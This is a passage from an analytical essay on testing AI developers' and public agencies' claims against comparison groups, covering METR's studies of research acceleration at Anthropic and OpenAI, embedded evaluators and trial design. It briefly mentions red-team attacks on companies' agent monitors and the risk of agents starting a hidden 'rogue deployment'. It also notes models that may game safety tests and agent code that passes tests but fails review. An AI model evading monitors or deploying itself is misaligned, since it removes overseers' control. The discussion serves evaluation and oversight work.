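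Evaluators can also gain attention by reporting a critical finding. In a 1970s experiment in Kansas City, researchers varied police patrols across 15 beats and reported that patrols made no difference to crime. Two criminologists later argued that the experiment was biased against finding success, because robbery had differed substantially between the beats and the experiment had too little statistical power to confirm the difference. The null result influenced policing for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 hot spots found that patrols did reduce crime. Low power alone can explain the original mistake, but the publicity probably made it harder to correct.

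The same two criminologists offered their own work as a case in which developers reported worse results than outsiders. They had helped to develop restorative justice conferences, where offenders meet their victims, and their four trials of them in Canberra found no average effect on later convictions. Independent evaluators of eight other trials found a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.29. The comparison shows that a developer's result isn't always the more favourable one. It doesn't show that the developers judged their own programme more harshly, because the trials took place in different countries and used the conferences differently.

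Seven of those eight trials also show how hard it is to keep developers out of an independent evaluation. The British government asked the developers to comment on a draft of the independent evaluators' final report. The developers objected to its measure of reoffending and suggested combining the trials. None of the seven had a significant result alone, but together they showed a significant 27% fall in reconvictions. Combining them may have improved the analysis, since each trial was small, but the developers who suggested it had an interest in the result.

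An authority can reduce both risks by letting the developer inspect the installation and comment on the analysis plan before the trial starts. The developer should confirm in writing that the tool is ready for a fair test. Outsiders should then collect the data and publish the results without needing the developer's permission, and include any objections the developer raises.

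## What frontier AI developers report and what outsiders found

Frontier AI developers are often deployers too, because their staff are among the heaviest users of their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research. They also report on misuse, safeguards, incidents and risks. Most of these reports lack a comparison that would show what the models or safeguards changed.

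| What developers publish | Typical figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gains | Code written, hours that AI agents ran, tasks finished | Usually an earlier period, rarely similar staff without AI |
| Misuse caught | Accounts banned | None with the misuse that the company missed |
| Safeguard performance | Share of harmful test requests blocked | Often an earlier model, less often attacks that outsiders designed |
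| Incident reports | Failures the company noticed | None with the failures it didn't notice |
| Risk reports | A risk level, such as "low" | The company's own thresholds and its previous report |

Misuse figures are especially hard to check because only the company can see what its users do. A company that bans 500 accounts may have caught nearly all the offenders or very few. Outsiders could open test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many the company catches, much as Mansfield sent volunteers on the watchlist past the police cameras.

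### Programmers who felt faster

METR's 2025 trial tested whether AI tools save time for experienced open-source programmers. The programmers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This let METR compare each programmer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers mattered less than in the police report trial.

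The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports a trial in which programmers were 19% slower with AI, although they had expected it to make them faster and afterwards believed it had. The trial didn't show that AI slows everyone down, because these programmers knew their projects well and so had less to gain from an assistant than newcomers would.

Correcting the AI's code may explain some of the lost time. When METR later had an AI agent attempt tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed automated tests but very rarely passed manual review (*Progress Report*, 2025). Automated tests check whether a program behaves as intended, while reviewers also consider whether other people can understand and maintain it.

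The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models appeared to be speeding programmers up. But some programmers were no longer willing to work without AI, which made the results of its follow-up trial unreliable, including the 18% gain that some people have quoted.

A trial can badly underestimate the benefit of AI if people keep the tasks it helps with most out of the trial. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and saves nothing on the rest. The overall saving is 25%, but if the programmer withholds every task that AI speeds up to avoid having to do it by hand, the trial will find no saving. Work is also hard to time when someone runs several agents at once and works on something else in the meantime.

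Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the measure. For March 2025, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value, although METR's trial had found that tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. The respondents did different work from the programmers in the trial, so both results could be right. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

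### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the shared versions of projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from standard economic models that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagreed.

Kwa assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same feature, and half of the features are ones nobody would have bothered with before, an eightfold increase in code contains only twice as much of the work that people used to do. The extra features may still have some value. A more direct test would compare the research results of similar teams with different access to AI, but a company racing its competitors has little reason to limit a team's access.

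### Anthropic's factor of two

Faster research benefits an AI company, but it is also a safety concern because models could improve faster than people can check them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

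METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also relied substantially on evidence it had not made public.

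In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

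Anthropic's public statement was therefore literally consistent with its estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. Anthropic did publicly acknowledge that it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the company might already have crossed its threshold.

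Unlike the vendors' claims about crime or paperwork, Anthropic's statement described a smaller effect from its tool than the evidence suggested. A reader who reduced every company figure by a third would have ended up further from METR's estimate. The same acceleration can impress investors and worry regulators, so it isn't obvious which way a company's interests would push its estimate.

### How METR measured the acceleration

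METR then investigated Anthropic's research directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

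The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

Suppose the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If weak early results had hidden an underlying pace of 14 points a year, the true acceleration would be only about 1.4. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, as do estimates of a crime tool's effect in cities that bought it after a bad year.

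| METR's analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using other evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the real uncertainty because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. The figure is lower with all developers' models, which METR suggested could be because Anthropic's earlier results understated its progress or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

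Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including the newer, unreleased internal models makes that reading harder to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

Even a correct estimate of the acceleration doesn't show how much of it AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

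Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

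The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than open-ended research. The one-line summary of AP (2026) omits that limit and describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR's outside check therefore raised Anthropic's public estimate but did not establish that the true figure was above two. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra reports that in an early November securities filing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

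### Why staff might feel twelve times faster

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. A 12-fold gain in their work could mean only a doubling in overall progress, because better models also depend on computing power.

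Cotra's argument runs as follows. Let s be the yearly growth in a model's capability that comes from better software, and c the growth that comes from more computing power. To double the total without any change in c, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

(2(s + c) − c) ÷ s = 2 + c ÷ s

The factor is 2.5 if software used to contribute twice as much as computing power, and 3 if they contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

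Software progress requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the work alone speeds up progress by a factor of only √2, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

That is close to the 12 times in the polls, but the match only weakly supports either number. The result depends heavily on how much researchers' work matters relative to experiments. A 2.5-fold acceleration in software implies about six times as much work by researchers if the two matter equally, under four times if their work has a weight of 0.7, and about 21 times if it has a weight of 0.3. METR's earlier trial is another reason for caution, since its programmers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

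### OpenAI's success rates by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail about which research tasks AI can do. It covers how much staff use agents, where researchers spend their time, and outputs such as code changes and experiments. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

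Part of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from staff choosing more suitable tasks. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and staff give them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks are later of the easier kind, the overall rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind. Tracking success on the same kinds of task over time would show how much the agents improved.

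A success rate also isn't a time saving. If a person has to do the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, then

average time = time to instruct and check + failure rate × time by hand

For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to instruct and check, a 79% success rate cuts the average time by 62%. A 46% success rate cuts it by 29%, and a 25% success rate by only 8%. If instructing and checking takes an hour, a 25% success rate adds a quarter of an hour. Some failed attempts will still contain useful work, so these figures somewhat understate the time saved. But an agent may appear to succeed when a careful reviewer would reject its work, as METR found with the programmers' tasks.

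An earlier OpenAI figure is an even weaker measure of productivity. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

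OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its weak results as well as its strong ones. Outsiders do not appear to have tested its success rates.

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, also published a study with a comparison group. It tested an assistant that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed records of the visits found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had the assistant than when they didn't.

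This study is better evidence than a survey of satisfied users, but the developer and the deployer ran it together, so it isn't an outside check of their claim. The reviewers also judged visits from written records. If the assistant prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some visits could have looked better without any change in the patient's care. Outsiders could test for this by comparing return visits and hospital admissions for patients whose clinicians did and didn't have the assistant.

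### Outside checks on safeguards and risk reports

A company can test a safeguard thoroughly and still not notice where it isn't running. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a software classifier that screens for dangerous requests (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026). As a result, the company raised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk, though not above "low".

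If a classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests it examines, but a gap leaves it examining only 80% of them, it blocks 76% overall. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would still show 95%, even if an outsider ran it, so outsiders have to test the product that customers use. Anthropic's disclosure, like Amsterdam's report on its failed welfare model, is fairly credible because it made its publisher look worse.

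METR's home page lists exercises in which its staff tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. It also lists an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In its first assessment across several companies, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). This is a judgement about what could happen, so a lack of such incidents wouldn't disprove it.

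Other reviews checked a company's reasoning more than its facts. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one model generally represented the evidence clearly. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can notice a bad argument or a missing explanation, but not a measurement that the company got wrong or left out.

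### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The number of software flaws a company says its AI has found is only a proxy for better security. If the AI finds 5,000 flaws and maintainers fix 200 of them, the company can truthfully report all 5,000, but only the 200 fixes have made the software safer. The other 4,800 aren't necessarily false alarms, because many of the reports may be recent and maintainers may have too little time to deal with them.

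A study could compare how many AI-found flaws maintainers fix within 90 days of a report with how many equally serious flaws found by people they fix in the same time. That would show whether the AI's reports are less useful or simply too numerous, but not how many of the same flaws people would have found without AI.

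## How far the public-sector record carries over to frontier AI

The argument from public-sector tools to frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When researchers ran controlled comparisons of public-sector tools, deployers' figures usually turned out to overstate what the tools had changed, or to measure something else.
2. This happened mainly because deployers held the data, chose the measure and had a stake in the result, and because a tool's effect depended on the people using it.
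3. Frontier AI developers report on their own systems under the same conditions.
4. So a developer's figure is weak evidence of what its system changed until somebody checks it against a comparison group.

The first premise fits most of the tools studied, but researchers and journalists chose those tools. If they favored tools that had already drawn complaints, the record makes the typical tool look worse than it is. The second premise is plausible but largely untested. Reviews in medicine and education support only the part about having a stake in the result.

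The conclusion is narrow enough to hold despite both doubts. It includes no claim about whether companies exaggerate, or by how much, and Anthropic in fact publicly claimed a lower research speed than METR estimated.

### What carries over

Control of the data is probably a bigger problem with AI companies than with public authorities. Researchers got the American detention rules through information requests, and auditors inspect Britain's welfare department for Parliament. Freedom of information laws generally don't apply to private companies.

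AI companies also have more freedom to choose the measure. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. When a model scores well on tests of whether it behaves as intended, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the tests.

The effect of a safeguard depends on how users respond to it, much as the effect of a patrol map depends on how officers use it. A user whose request is refused by a chatbot can rephrase it or try another company's model, and the original request still counts as blocked.

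### What differs

The Swiss refugee trial took more than six years from the first placement to the published result. AI models change within months, so a trial that slow would describe a product nobody uses any more.

Chatbots also have more open-ended uses. Refugee placement has an obvious outcome to measure, employment, but people use the same chatbot for code, medical questions and company, and no single outcome covers all of these. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A trial therefore has to test a specific claim about a particular product.

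Developers, however, can randomize far more easily than any police force. Shreveport had six districts to randomize, while a company can give a new feature to a random tenth of its users overnight. Software companies routinely do this to choose between versions of a product. Lack of statistical power is a fair excuse for many of the inconclusive public-sector trials, but rarely for a large AI company.

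### How many conversations a trial needs

Rare harms are the exception, because even a very large trial may record few of them. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. If a harm occurs once per 100,000 conversations and a safeguard cuts it by 20%, p₁ is 0.00001 and p₂ is 0.000008, so n is about 35 million. The expected number of harmful conversations is then 353 in the group without the safeguard and 282 in the group with it.

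| Harm without the safeguard | Per group, to detect a 20% fall | Per group, to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 350,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.5 billion | 470 million |

A developer whose service handles 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure) could run the test by putting a tenth of them in each group, which would reach 35 million conversations per group in under four days. An outsider who held 10,000 test conversations would expect to see this harm 0.1 times, and so would need the developer's help to run the test.

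The trial actually needs more conversations, because harmful ones cluster. If they come in runs of five from the same user, it needs about five times as many.

Somebody also has to find the harmful conversations. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would produce about 35,000 false alarms in each group, which would hide a difference of 71 harmful conversations between the groups. People would have to read all of the roughly 71,000 flagged conversations, which would take about 2,400 hours at two minutes each. That is expensive but feasible.

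### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't query the model involved.

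Longer arrangements followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for any of the four.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
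|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | METR's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk staff, minus set categories | The two agreed on a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who holds the data? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who analyses it? | METR | Transluce |
| Who can stop publication? | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
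| Who pays? | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

Anthropic's arrangement is clearly broader, but its exclusion of customer data matters a great deal here. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists customer data among the things METR can't see, along with legally privileged material and the design of the models. Customer data presumably include users' conversations. If so, METR could study how a safeguard works but not measure what it changed for users.

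Anthropic also makes the final decision on what falls into a redactable category. METR can say when redactions affect its conclusions, and in November it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. METR found that nothing redacted from that report was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

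OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

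Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger exercise, with six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, which is a valuable protection. But its protocols provide for disclosure periods before publication, and in such a fast-moving field a delay can make a finding useless. 春夏冬's account of Anthropic's terms mentions no right to delay.

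METR accepts no payment for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work, on the grounds that no pooled or government fund exists yet. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out payment that depends on the findings. A flat fee meets that condition, but the client still decides whether to rehire the firm. Unpaid evaluators have a milder version of the same problem, since they need the company to invite them back.

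OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. They may well catch dangerous behaviour, but they won't show how ChatGPT affects the people who use it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations." The code also requires signatories to monitor risks after release, but they can do that without a comparison group.

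Of the American states that Charnock and colleagues describe in detail, Illinois goes furthest. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, so, as with the official audits of the American detention score, a company could pass without anybody learning whether its safeguards work. California's SB 53 requires similar disclosures, as well as reports of critical safety incidents, but no such audit.

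The Next Web reported that the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a November 2026 declaration, promises outside testing only "where appropriate". None of these texts appears to require a controlled estimate of the effect of a deployed system or safeguard. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

### A trial that outsiders could check

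Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. A randomized rollout suits claims about widely used products, such as a company's claim that its new filter will cut by 20% the number of conversations in which its chatbot writes a usable scam message.

The company and an outside evaluator would first register a plan that fixes the definition of a scam message, the number of users, the end date and the analysis. The company would then list the eligible accounts and send the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the list, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. The evaluator would supply a random number only after receiving the fingerprint, and a published formula would combine that number with each account's identifier to assign the account to one of two groups. This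 procedure would let an outsider catch a mistake like the one in the Colorado child protection trial, where the developers' software corrupted part of the randomization. Both groups would use the same model, and any update during the trial would go to both.

The new filter must not be used to count scams, because it would miss the same ones it fails to block. A separate detector should search the logs of both groups, and the people who read the flagged conversations shouldn't know which group each came from. The logs could stay on the company's computers as long as the evaluator chooses what to sample.

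Checking for scams that the detector missed is hard. If the evaluator read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no scams, the true rate among all unflagged conversations could still be 30 per 100,000, which is 30 times the rate the trial is meant to measure. Planting known scams would work better. The evaluator could open ordinary accounts, get the chatbot to write 400 scam messages and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 90%, the estimate is accurate to within about three percentage points.

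Finally, the evaluator would run the registered analysis and publish it after a fixed period, say 30 days, whatever the company thought of the result. The company could redact details in agreed categories, but not the main estimate, its confidence interval or the number of users.

The result would still be a proxy, since refused scammers can go elsewhere, but it would be much better evidence than a count of blocked requests.

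### Objections to such a trial

Privacy is a serious objection, because reviewers would read some 71,000 conversations, nearly all innocent and some intimate. Software can remove names first, but not perfectly, and the company should tell users that outsiders may read their messages. It would be less intrusive if the company's own staff read the conversations first. The evaluator would then recheck the 600 or so that staff counted as harmful, plus a random sample of the rest. This would give the company more control over the count, so the planted scams would matter more.

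Companies will also want to protect trade secrets. This is a better reason to redact research plans than trial results, since a competitor learns very little from hearing that a filter cut scam messages by 12%. A scammer might learn more from an account of how the filter fails. The company could reasonably ask to delay publishing those details until it has fixed the fault, if the plan sets a deadline for publishing them.

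Withholding a safeguard from the control group seems ethically defensible here, because those users would keep all the existing protections and the company could give the new filter to everybody outside the trial. If the filter worked as hoped, the control group would produce about 71 more scam messages than it would have with the filter. On the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, that is roughly a third of the 200 or so messages the filter would prevent each day once everyone had it. The trial might also show that the filter does nothing or mostly blocks innocent requests.

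That reasoning fails for safeguards against helping with biological weapons, where a single conversation could contribute to a catastrophe. A company should apply such a safeguard to all users at once and let outsiders attack it. With several hundred attempts, the outsiders could measure how often it stops the attacks they thought of, but not how many real attempts it prevents.
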